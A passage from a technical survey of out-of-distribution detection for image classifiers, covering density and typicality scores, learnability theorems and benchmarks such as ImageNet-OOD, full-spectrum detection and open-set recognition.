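½ | d − ‖x‖² | ≤ ε

If the Gaussian is centred on a uniformly grey image, then grey is its most likely image by density, yet no sample looks grey.

A typicality test would flag the grey image, but it can miss other unfamiliar data. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it can fail when the typical set of the unfamiliar data lies inside that of the model. This is more likely for a model of varied data, because its typical set is larger. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that the test accounts only for the entropy of the familiar data. It can therefore miss unfamiliar data whose entropy and divergence both differ from those of the familiar data but add up to the same total.

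It's also unclear what typicality should mean for photographs. Wang and colleagues, who fitted the single Gaussian to pixels, know of results guaranteeing this kind of concentration only for special families of distributions, which don't cover natural images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that one has to choose which property should be typical. The origin is an extremely atypical sample of the Gaussian above if judged by its distance from the centre, but a perfectly typical one if judged by the average of its values. A vector of 3,072 ones has exactly the typical length, but its average is 55 standard deviations from zero.

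### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which applies to a perfect model in any number of dimensions. A density depends on the units and coordinates in which one records the data. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then in one dimension

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Recording z = f(x) instead of x lowers the density where f stretches the axis and raises it where f compresses it. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 2 at x = 1 and 0.4 at x = 0.2, so a density score treats 0.2 as more anomalous. If we record z = x³ instead, the density becomes 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which is 0.67 at x = 1 and 3.3 at x = 0.2. The ranking reverses, although x and z contain the same information. With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so neither a density score nor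 a typicality test can distinguish between points.

Distances have the same weakness. The mean of x is 2/3, so 0.2 is farther from it than 1 is. Cubing turns 0.2 into 0.008 and leaves 1 unchanged, but the mean of x³ is 0.4, so 1 is now the farther point. Stretching or rotating the whole space doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance if the covariance is refitted, but a nonlinear transformation such as cubing can reorder its scores. A neural network's layers apply many such transformations.

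Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score everywhere, and that changing one coordinate of the input is enough to achieve this. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of any familiar point and any outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, as a flow is trained to do, therefore doesn't determine which inputs end up near its centre.

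One of their examples uses ordinary colour values. About one pixel in a thousand is pure white, and nearly all the others are shades of black. The black pixels spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than the white pixels do, so black and white have the same density. A density score flags neither of them, but it does flag a particular dark grey that a person would hardly notice among the blacks.

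In practice, camera sensors, image processing and resizing all transform pixel values, and engineers choose them for reasons unrelated to detection. The proofs cover continuous data, but Le Lan and Dinh expect a similar dependence on arbitrary choices for text, such as how the text is split into tokens.

### The density that is missing

Both densities are needed to decide whether an input is unfamiliar. Write π for the share of unfamiliar inputs and p(x) for the density of the familiar ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

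P(OOD | x) / P(familiar | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Li and colleagues argue from this that p(x) alone cannot answer the question, because it is only the denominator of the ratio. The ratio also stays the same under a change of coordinates, since both densities change by the same factor.

In their example, the familiar data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar data follow N(2, 1). The ratio is

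p(x | OOD) / p(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

This rises steadily with x, so the best possible detector flags large values of x and has an AUROC of 0.921. A perfect model of the familiar data instead ranks inputs by their distance from 0. It gives −2 the same score as 2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar.

Suppose the detector uses the density of N(μ, 1), where μ may be wrong. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model gets arbitrarily bad, but its ranking approaches the best possible one. The table also gives results for unfamiliar data on the other side, from N(−2, 1).

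| Model mean μ | Divergence from the familiar data (nats) | AUROC against N(2, 1) | AUROC against N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.919 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 | 0.081 |

Models with means of 1 and −1 describe the familiar data equally badly, but the first is useless for detecting data from N(2, 1) and the second is nearly optimal. This supports Li and colleagues. But the last column shows that the improvement depends on knowing which side the unfamiliar data will come from. Someone who doesn't know would do well to keep the accurate model.

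Li and colleagues also found real cases in which a better density model was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fitted the class Gaussians behind the Mahalanobis distance to features from a ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The Gaussians' likelihood on familiar data fell at each step, while their AUROC for detecting new ImageNet classes rose.

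They next trained flows of various sizes on CelebA portraits and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows with the worst likelihoods were poor detectors. AUROC rose as likelihood improved up to a point, then fell as likelihood kept improving. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well, but failed badly on close-up images of textures. It could often reconstruct those textures accurately from noisy copies, even though it had never trained on them.

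In these experiments, how well a model fitted the familiar data did not reliably predict how well it detected unfamiliar data. This does not mean that worse models are generally better detectors.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

No detector can work against every unfamiliar distribution. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs, and the unfamiliar inputs come from the familiar distribution with that 5% removed. The detector never flags these inputs, even though their distribution is different. Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would catch 5% of the unfamiliar ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved a general result of this kind in 2021. As Le Lan and Dinh summarise it, no test beats chance at telling a given distribution from an unspecified alternative.

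Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 paper on when a detector can learn its task from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if the learned classifier's error approaches the lowest error possible within its family of classifiers as the number of examples grows. The error must approach that minimum at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

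They show that this requires a simple condition. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs, R_in the error on familiar inputs and R_out the error on unfamiliar ones. Then for every α,

min [(1 − α) R_in + α R_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

The condition requires that a single classifier handling both kinds of input (the left side) can do as well as separate classifiers chosen for each (the right side).

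The two Gaussians from the previous example violate it. Accepting everything makes no errors on familiar data, and rejecting everything makes none on unfamiliar data, so the right-hand side is zero. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, the best single threshold is x = 1, which misclassifies 16% of each group. If only 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best threshold moves to 2.1. Because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, the best threshold can't be determined from them, however much training data there is.

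AUROC doesn't depend on α, but the ranking that maximises it depends on the out-of-distribution data. The best ranking against N(2, 1) puts large values of x first, and the best ranking against N(−2, 1) puts them last. Each has an AUROC of 0.921 on its own task, but no ranking exceeds 0.855 against an equal mixture of the two. Fang and colleagues prove that, if every possible distribution is allowed, detection is not learnable by either measure for any non-trivial family of classifiers or rankings.

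Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data causes the problem in these examples, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable without it. Their result holds under mild conditions for families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different ways a family can divide up a set of points. Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that they can learn a classification task. For detection, though, a finite VC dimension means that some pairs of distributions need a boundary the family cannot draw, and the best compromise again depends on the unknown share.

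When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, large enough standard fully connected networks can still learn to detect the unfamiliar ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In the simplest case, with one familiar class, the family of networks must be able to represent practically every way of dividing the inputs. Digital images of a fixed size technically meet the finiteness requirement, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

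A more useful theorem applies when the familiar data come from one of a finite number of distributions, such as existing image datasets. In that case, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might occur. The detector's excess error can then shrink at nearly the rate of 1/√n for n examples. Whether the condition on classifiers holds depends on which unfamiliar distributions are possible. According to Fang and colleagues, it can hold for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector and that different settings need different detectors.

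### Restricting the alternatives

These theorems limit what anyone can guarantee, but the cases that defeat a detector may be artificial. For example, a collection of ordinary cat photographs that lacks the oddest 5% would not worry anyone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) argues that part of the pessimism comes from requiring one learning rate for all problems. When it lets the number of examples needed vary with the problem, several of the negative results become positive.

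Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reached the surprisingly hopeful conclusion that the failures must come from imperfect models. They assumed that the unfamiliar images people care about never occur in the familiar distribution, so an ideal model would give those images zero density. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption, because adding even slight random noise to the familiar images gives every possible image some density. This objection is weaker than it looks, since a density can be positive and still extremely low. That weakness doesn't affect Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates, which applies wherever the familiar data have a positive density.

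The other option is to use knowledge about which differences matter. Li and colleagues imagine familiar data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of individual breeds will rate any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat. This difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other animals, and a model that records only "dog" or "cat" would work better. The coarser representation helps because it discards the right details, and choosing those details requires some idea of what the detector is for.

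Wang and colleagues' white-noise test, which checks for correlated prediction errors, shows how much a modest assumption can establish. For familiar images, the test statistic divided by the number of correlations checked should be near 1. If an unfamiliar image has 3,072 values and one of the ten correlations checked is 0.2, the expected ratio is at least 3,072 × 0.2² / 10, or about 12.

The test can therefore catch outliers that typicality misses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats the same pair of values and whose vector length exactly matches that of the typical set. A typicality test accepts it, but the correlation between every second value shows that it is an outlier. For real images, they improved the test by keeping only correlations between vertically aligned pixels, where they expected unexplained structure to appear. This choice makes sense for photographs,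 whose neighbouring pixels are related in known ways, but any other kind of data would need its own choice of correlations.

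## Controlled tests of new classes against changes of appearance

A test that pairs CIFAR-10 with house numbers can't show whether a detector reacts to content or to appearance. To find out, researchers need test images that differ from the training images in only one of these ways.

Changing only the appearance of images is fairly easy. Three standard test sets do this for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the usual version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and every image in them belongs to one of those classes. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other corruptions to ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 of the classes, including cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches.

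Changing only the content of images is harder than changing only their appearance, because photographs of new classes usually come from a different collection with its own look. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) dealt with this in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking new classes from the same source as the training data.

### Building the test set

That source is ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Its creators gathered all the images in the same way, so images of the new classes should look much like images of the old ones. The main difficulty is that some supposedly new classes overlap with old ones. An earlier test set from the same source included "pastry dough" as a new class, although ImageNet-1K already has a class called "dough".

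Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky first removed the 1,000 known classes and every class above or below them in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet gets its labels. They then removed all living things, because WordNet classifies these inconsistently. For example, the class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not above "cattle" in the hierarchy.

Some of the remaining classes were still too similar to known ones. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin in a photograph, and nearly every picture of an aqualung also shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images from 637 classes. The set has no new animals or plants, so it doesn't test how well detectors identify unfamiliar species.

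### New classes against renditions

The study covered nine detectors and 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The detectors included the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, as well as newer methods such as ViM and Max-Cosine. ViM combines the logits with the activations just before the last layer, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between those activations and each class's weights.

Each detector had to tell ImageNet-OOD images, which show new classes, apart from images of known classes. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the 13 networks, for four kinds of known-class image.

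| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.807 | 0.554 | 0.363 | 0.380 |

All nine detectors scored below 0.5 on renditions and sketches. They tended to rate a cartoon of a known object as more anomalous than an ordinary photograph of an unknown one. The softmax score was close to chance, and the other eight did worse. On corrupted photographs, however, the softmax score did slightly better than chance.

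The detectors flagged many renditions that the classifier had labelled correctly. A high anomaly score could still be a useful warning for the many renditions that classifiers mislabel. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each threshold so that the detector flagged 75% of the new-class images. At that setting, the softmax score flagged 18% of correctly labelled ordinary photographs and 42% of correctly labelled renditions. The figures were 19% and 61% for energy, and 22% and 69% for ViM.

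Another possibility is that renditions are further from the training data than the new classes are. To check this, the researchers used a separate network, trained on unlabelled photographs outside ImageNet, to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K image. They divided the renditions and the new-class images into 100 groups each by distance, and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC for each set. For energy, the line started at about 0.86 for renditions and 0.77 for new classes. The difference was statistically significant for energy, ViM and a third newer detector, ReAct, but not for the softmax score. Distance measured by one network is an imperfect control, but the result makes this explanation less likely.

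A single photograph of an ostrich shows the effect on a smaller scale. A classifier labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and by energy, ViM and ReAct, it was more familiar than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident in the correct label, and by its softmax score the photograph was still more familiar than 95% of those images. By the other three scores, the share fell from 99% to 84% for energy, 62% for ViM and 61% for ReAct.

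### What the newer detectors had gained

With appearance held nearly fixed, the newer detectors hardly improved on the softmax baseline. The best of them, Max-Cosine, had an AUROC of 0.807 against ordinary photographs, compared with 0.798 for softmax.

On OpenImage-O, a set of new-class images from a different source, ViM had beaten the softmax score by 0.043. ASH-B, which discards most of an image's activations before computing the logits, had beaten it by 0.055. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's advantage disappeared and ASH-B did slightly worse than softmax. Among the images on which the scores disagreed most, ViM tended to flag pictures of textures, and ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text.

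*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, reports a similar pattern in other test sets. On ImageNet-1K, ASH raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96 for the easier sets of new images but only from 0.76 to 0.78 for the harder ones.

Some of the remaining gains would not help a user who wants to catch mistakes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky split the photographs of known classes into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. Replacing the softmax score with the largest logit did not improve the separation of new classes from correctly labelled photographs (AUROC went from 0.869 to 0.863). It improved only the separation of new classes from mislabelled photographs (from 0.547 to 0.618), by scoring the mislabelled photographs as more familiar.

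### Detectors on untrained networks

The researchers also ran seven of the detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks had not been trained, so no image could be more familiar to them than another. A score that measures familiarity should therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 for any pair of image sets.

For the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was close to 0.5. But the detectors scored severely blurred photographs as more anomalous than clean ones, and noisy photographs as less anomalous. They also tended to score renditions as less anomalous than ordinary photographs. The results were similar for two other network designs, except that ViM did not show the bias on one of them.

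An untrained network can produce these differences because it is still a fixed function of its input. One plausible explanation is that blurring removes fine contrast and so shrinks the activations and logits, while noise adds fine contrast and enlarges them. The logit-based scores would then change with blur and noise even if the network had learned nothing from training data.

A detector that separates blurred images from clean ones may be relying on the network's architecture, although people usually take its success as evidence that the network has learned what familiar data look like. The only way to tell is to run the same test on an untrained network, a control that is also available for checkpoints. Architecture alone cannot explain the result for renditions, because the untrained networks made renditions look more familiar, and training must have caused the reversal that made them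 look less familiar to trained networks.

### Full-spectrum detection

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed including changes of appearance in the benchmark. Restyled images of known classes count as familiar, as do the ordinary test images, and the detector should flag only new classes.

One of their tests used a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with the printed letters of notMNIST as the new classes. In the usual version, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.89. When the researchers added house numbers and another set of handwritten digits to the familiar images, the AUROC fell to 0.33. The size of the drop depends partly on the mixture, in which the added digits outnumbered the original ones by more than three to one.

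The usual version can be solved from style alone. Yang, Zhou and Liu took the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect an image's style. A simple density model of these numbers detected the letters with an AUROC of 0.998, better than every established method they tried. Wang, Vaze and Han found a similar division between layers in a network trained on four classes of CIFAR-10. Images of the other six classes produced ordinary activations in the early layers and unusual ones only in later layers. House numbers produced unusual activations in the early layers, but their later activations looked more ordinary.

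Yang, Zhou and Liu used this division to correct for style:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here x stands for the features from the network's last layers, which reflect both content and style, and xₙ for the first-layer statistics. Like the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, the score subtracts a term for the background. The subtraction is valid only if content and style vary independently. SEM raised the AUROC for letters in the full-spectrum test to 0.97, but in a similar test with photographs, where CIFAR-100 supplied the new classes, it reached only 0.75, compared with 0.70 for softmax. When Wang, Vaze and Han tried SEM on three small open-set tests, its average AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

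Zhang, Yang and colleagues extended full-spectrum detection to ImageNet by adding corrupted photographs, renditions and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs to the familiar images. They concluded that the task is a significant challenge for all current approaches. Training the classifier on altered images helped in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests.

These benchmarks are also flawed, because they restyle only the known classes. *ImageNet-OOD* had the same flaw when it compared sketches of known objects with photographs of unknown ones. A detector that reacts to both content and style can fail such a test because the change in style is larger than the change in content. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore matches the appearance of the known and new classes.

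Some detectors fail even when known and new classes change appearance together. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on streams of images in which both groups go through the same gradual changes, such as a change in the weather. Methods that rely on information about the training distribution fell to an AUROC of around 0.5. The paper's own method, which updates the direction separating the two groups as images arrive, scored at least 0.09 higher than existing methods. It needs batches that contain both known and new classes under the same conditions, so it would be less useful for a single odd image.

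### Attempts to make detectors ignore style

Detectors based on CLIP seem to handle renditions much better. *ClusterMine* used a large CLIP model to distinguish renditions of known classes from six sets of new-class images, including ImageNet-OOD. The paper's own method sorts a long list of words into those that fit the known classes and those that don't, then compares each image with both groups. Its average AUROC over the six sets was 0.91, compared with 0.95 when the known images were ordinary photographs. That is far above the 0.48 that the softmax score reached with ordinary classifiers, but the figures are not directly comparable, because ImageNet-OOD was the hardest of the six sets in the test with ordinary photographs. CLIP's training data also probably included plenty of cartoons and sketches, as well as many of the supposedly new classes. And the word list gives the detector names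 for things outside the known classes, so it has some description of what might be new.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that it made a network trained on CIFAR-10 better at detecting most kinds of new class, but that it could also significantly reduce the network's accuracy on known classes whose appearance had changed.

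Outlier exposure also scaled poorly in Wang, Vaze and Han's tests. It was nearly perfect on their small OOD benchmarks, where the training outliers resembled the test images. On larger and more detailed datasets, its average AUROC for new classes was 0.81 with one collection of outliers and 0.71 with another, compared with 0.84 for ordinary training.

### When a change of appearance should raise an alarm

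The same experimental result can count for or against a detector, depending on what the detector is for. Wang, Vaze and Han treat semantic and covariate shift as separate axes and want to detect both. Their example is a self-driving car trained in daylight. The system should give a warning when it first encounters a bicycle, and also at night, when it may recognise ordinary cars less reliably.

In Wang, Vaze and Han's tests, switching from the softmax score to energy raised the AUROC for detecting renditions from 0.81 to 0.87, but the AUROC for new classes that were relatively easy to distinguish from the known ones stayed at 0.80. *ImageNet-OOD*, by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, also found that energy reacts more strongly than the softmax score to renditions but is no better at finding new classes. They consider the stronger reaction a defect, whereas Wang, Vaze and Han consider it an improvement.

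Wang, Vaze and Han also propose a compromise called outlier-aware accuracy. It counts an accepted image as correct if the classifier labels it correctly, and a flagged image as correct if the classifier would have got it wrong. A detector should therefore flag a sketch only if the classifier mislabels it. Averaged over all thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy was 0.661 for the softmax score and 0.655 for energy, so energy's apparent advantage disappeared.

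In some applications, only appearance matters. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, want to detect faulty sensors and degraded images. They train a flow to predict an image's fine detail from a blurred copy, and use its density to detect abnormal detail. Flows' sensitivity to local pixel patterns made them poor at recognising new objects, but it helps with this task.

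### Graded shifts

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that detectors respond to content more than the results so far might suggest. They argue that no sharp boundary separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images, so they measure how far each image has shifted instead of dividing images into two groups.

They used CLIP to turn images into feature vectors, and learned a rotation that puts content in one half of the vector and style in the other. They wrote short texts that varied only the object or only the style, and trained the rotation so that each change affected mainly the matching half. They measured an image's semantic shift as the distance between its content half and those of its near neighbours in ImageNet-1K, and its covariate shift as the same distance for the style half. They divided each shift into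 eight levels and so sorted 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into 64 groups.

Eight detectors were tested on an ImageNet classifier. For most of them, AUROC rose by nearly 0.4 from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest, but it changed little for the gradient-based GradNorm and the feature-based RankFeat. Greater covariate shift slightly reduced AUROC for nearly every detector, perhaps because it made the content harder for the network to recognise.

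This seems to contradict *ImageNet-OOD*, but the range of styles explains much of the difference. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of ordinary photographs, with few style changes as drastic as a tattoo or a piece of origami. Long and colleagues therefore generated a second set of images in 51 styles, such as stained glass and papercut. Most detectors still responded to content, but many now also rated images as more anomalous when the style shift was larger. The table shows the average change in AUROC per level of shift.

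| Detector | Content, ImageNet-21K | Style, ImageNet-21K | Content, generated images | Style, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | +0.056 | −0.020 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| Mahalanobis | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.027 | +0.029 |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.066 | −0.022 | +0.033 | +0.017 |

In the generated images, style had almost no effect on the softmax score but affected the Mahalanobis distance about as much as content did. Comparisons between columns are rough, because one level of style shift may differ in size from one level of content shift.

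CLIP's measurements are also imperfect, because the style half of the vector contains some information about content. Long and colleagues checked both halves by using each to classify ImageNet photographs. The content half was right 67% of the time, close to the 70% for the full vector. The style half was right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes.

Across these studies, most detectors respond strongly when the content is very different and the style is ordinary. They fail when a new class resembles the known ones, or when a known class appears in an unusual style. The results therefore don't support the broader claim that detectors ignore content.

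### A cat and a dog–vehicle classifier

All these tests assume that someone can say which changes are semantic. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give an example where this is unclear. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell dogs from vehicles, and we show it a cat. "Cat" is not one of its classes, so by the usual definition the cat is a semantic shift and the detector should flag the image.

But the training data would look the same if the intended classes were "animal" and "vehicle" and the only animals in the collection were dogs. The cat would then be an unusual example of a known class. This is covariate shift, and the classifier should accept the cat and label it "animal". We can't tell which task the classifier has learned from the photographs or from its accuracy on them, because both rules label every dog and vehicle correctly.

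To avoid such cases, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky broadened each of the 1,000 known classes as far as they could while keeping the classes separate. For each pair of classes, they found the closest WordNet category that contains both, and they stopped broadening a class before it reached any of these shared categories. They then excluded new classes that fell inside the broadened ones. In the example, "dog" would broaden to "animal", so the cat would be excluded.

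This makes the benchmark cleaner, but someone using a detector can't remove the awkward cases in advance. They have to decide whether a cat counts as new, which depends on what they want the classifier to do.

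## Comparisons across many trained classifiers

A detector's success depends on the classifier it uses as well as on the images. Researchers have kept the test images fixed and varied the classifier to find out which ones make detection easier.

The first open-set method for deep networks was OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). They found that thresholding the softmax probability helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but get confident labels from a classifier. OpenMax adds an "unknown" output to the network. It records the average logits of each class's training images and models how far the most extreme of those images lie from the average. If a new image lies unusually far from a class's average, OpenMax lowers the logit for that class and adds the amount removed to the unknown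 output.

Researchers then developed more elaborate methods, most of which reported large gains over the softmax baseline.

### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether improving an ordinary classifier could be enough for it to match these methods. They trained a small network on some of the classes in each of several standard datasets and tested it on the rest, using the softmax baseline and two versions of ARPL, a leading open-set method. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting new ones.

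Some of that correlation probably reflects the datasets, because handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from new digits. A second experiment avoided this problem by comparing networks of many designs on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. Vaze and colleagues chose two groups of 1,000 new classes, an easy group far from the known classes in the WordNet hierarchy and a hard group close to them. The correlation was 0.63 for the easy group and 0.88 for the hard one. Among ResNets, a family of networks with a common design, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.99, respectively. A vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did not fit the trend, but it had seen some of the "new" classes in an earlier stage of training.

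The published baselines had also been weak. On TinyImageNet, researchers usually compared their methods with a softmax AUROC of 0.577, which came from networks trained for only 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Vaze and colleagues improved the training step by step and replaced the softmax score with the largest logit, maxₖ fₖ(x).

| Training on TinyImageNet | Score | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC for new classes |
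|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | Softmax | 64.3% | 0.689 |
| 100 epochs | Largest logit | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | Largest logit | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| The same, with stronger image alterations | Largest logit | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| The same, for 600 epochs | Largest logit | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| The same, with warm-up and label smoothing | Largest logit | 84.2% | 0.830 |

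Warm-up starts training with small steps, and label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident. When the stronger version of ARPL was trained with similar improvements, its average AUROC over six benchmarks was within 0.001 of the plain classifier's. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods could therefore have come from better training.

Vaze and colleagues also followed one network through training to see why accuracy and detection improve together. At the start, the activations before the last layer had about the same overall size for all images. They then grew much more for known classes than for new ones. The training loss for an image of class c explains part of this:

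loss = −f_c(x) + log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

When the network classifies an image correctly, larger activations usually reduce the loss. When it scores a wrong class highest, larger activations increase the loss, so training keeps activations small for images that are hard to classify. Images from new classes tend to resemble these hard images. The largest logit preserves this difference in activation size, while softmax removes much of it.

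New classes that closely resemble known ones are still hard to detect. A network trained on 100 bird species detected new species with an AUROC of 0.883 when they shared few visible attributes with the known ones, and 0.793 when they were more similar. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", because classifiers tend to mistake such classes for known ones with high confidence.

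### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that the largest logit works mainly because a new object lacks familiar features, and not because the network has detected anything new. Leaving out a constant, the logit of class k is a weighted sum of the activations before the last layer:

fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ hⱼ(x)

Each activation hⱼ responds to patterns that helped the network tell the known classes apart. An object from a new class contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer terms add to each logit and the logits stay low. In a network trained on six classes of CIFAR-10, about ten activations exceeded 1 on average for an image from those classes, compared with six for an image from the other four.

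The missing activations could have come from the background, so Dietterich and Guyer ran an experiment on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They trained a classifier on eight classes and held out seven as new. They then blurred the object in each photograph from the eight known classes, left the background sharp, and recorded which activations changed.

This let them break down the drop in the largest logit for each new object. In the photograph with the lowest score, object-related features reduced the logit by about 7.5 compared with the average for the predicted class. Of this, 6.2 came from lower activity in features that normally respond to the object and count towards the class. Features that respond to the object but count against the class contributed only 0.13. If the network had responded to something new, we would expect those opposing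 features to matter more.

Across all 857 photographs of new objects, the features that count towards a class explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the photographs that the detector scored as most familiar, these features were more active than their average for known objects.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- The largest logit should do better than the Mahalanobis distance, because it gives most weight to the features relevant to each class. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.88 in five tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 for the Mahalanobis distance.
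- Hiding a known object should cause false alarms. Blurring the known objects in PASCAL VOC lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- Training on additional classes should help, because the network learns more specific features. With ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score ignored the 80 extra logits.

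All three results support the hypothesis, but they could have other explanations. A detector that did respond to novelty might also flag a badly blurred object, and extra classes could help simply by making the classifier better. The breakdown of individual logits is stronger evidence because it directly measures which features lower the score. The hypothesis may also help explain false alarms on renditions, since a tattoo of an ostrich lacks many features of a photographed one.

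Dietterich and Guyer point out that this kind of detector should fail when a photograph contains both a familiar object and a new one. The familiar object activates its usual features and keeps the largest logit high, so the detector misses the new object. They suggest finding each object first and scoring it separately, which requires a way to locate objects the classifier does not recognise.

### Features never learned and features that get in the way

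A detector can fail because the network's features do not distinguish new classes from known ones, or because the score makes poor use of features that do. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) separated these causes with an oracle, a classifier trained on the network's features for both known and new classes. If even the oracle fails, a better score is unlikely to help, and the network needs better features. Garrepalli concluded that both the features and the scores needed improvement.

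Li and colleagues, who made the argument from Bayes' rule, used a similar oracle to analyse the errors of the Mahalanobis distance. They took features from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet photographs from an unfamiliar set and measured its AUROC on held-out images. The unfamiliar sets were ImageNet-OOD, close-up textures, and iNaturalist's plants and animals.

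They then gave the Mahalanobis distance some of the same help. They combined the familiar and unfamiliar features, found the directions along which these varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. If A is an AUROC, the total error splits into three parts:

1 − A_all = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_selected − A_all) + (A_oracle − A_selected)

The first part is the error that remains even for the oracle, because the network never learned features that separate the two sets. The second is the error caused by irrelevant features, which disappears when the distance uses only the selected directions. The third is the remaining error.

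Even when a network has learned the right feature, random variation in its other features can hide that feature from a distance-based detector. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar images. Unfamiliar images differ only in the first feature, whose mean is 3. An oracle that uses this feature has an AUROC of 0.98, and a distance from the familiar mean computed from it alone has 0.97. The squared distance over all 512 features has an AUROC of only about 0.58, because it averages 512 for familiar images and 521 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of about 32 in each group.

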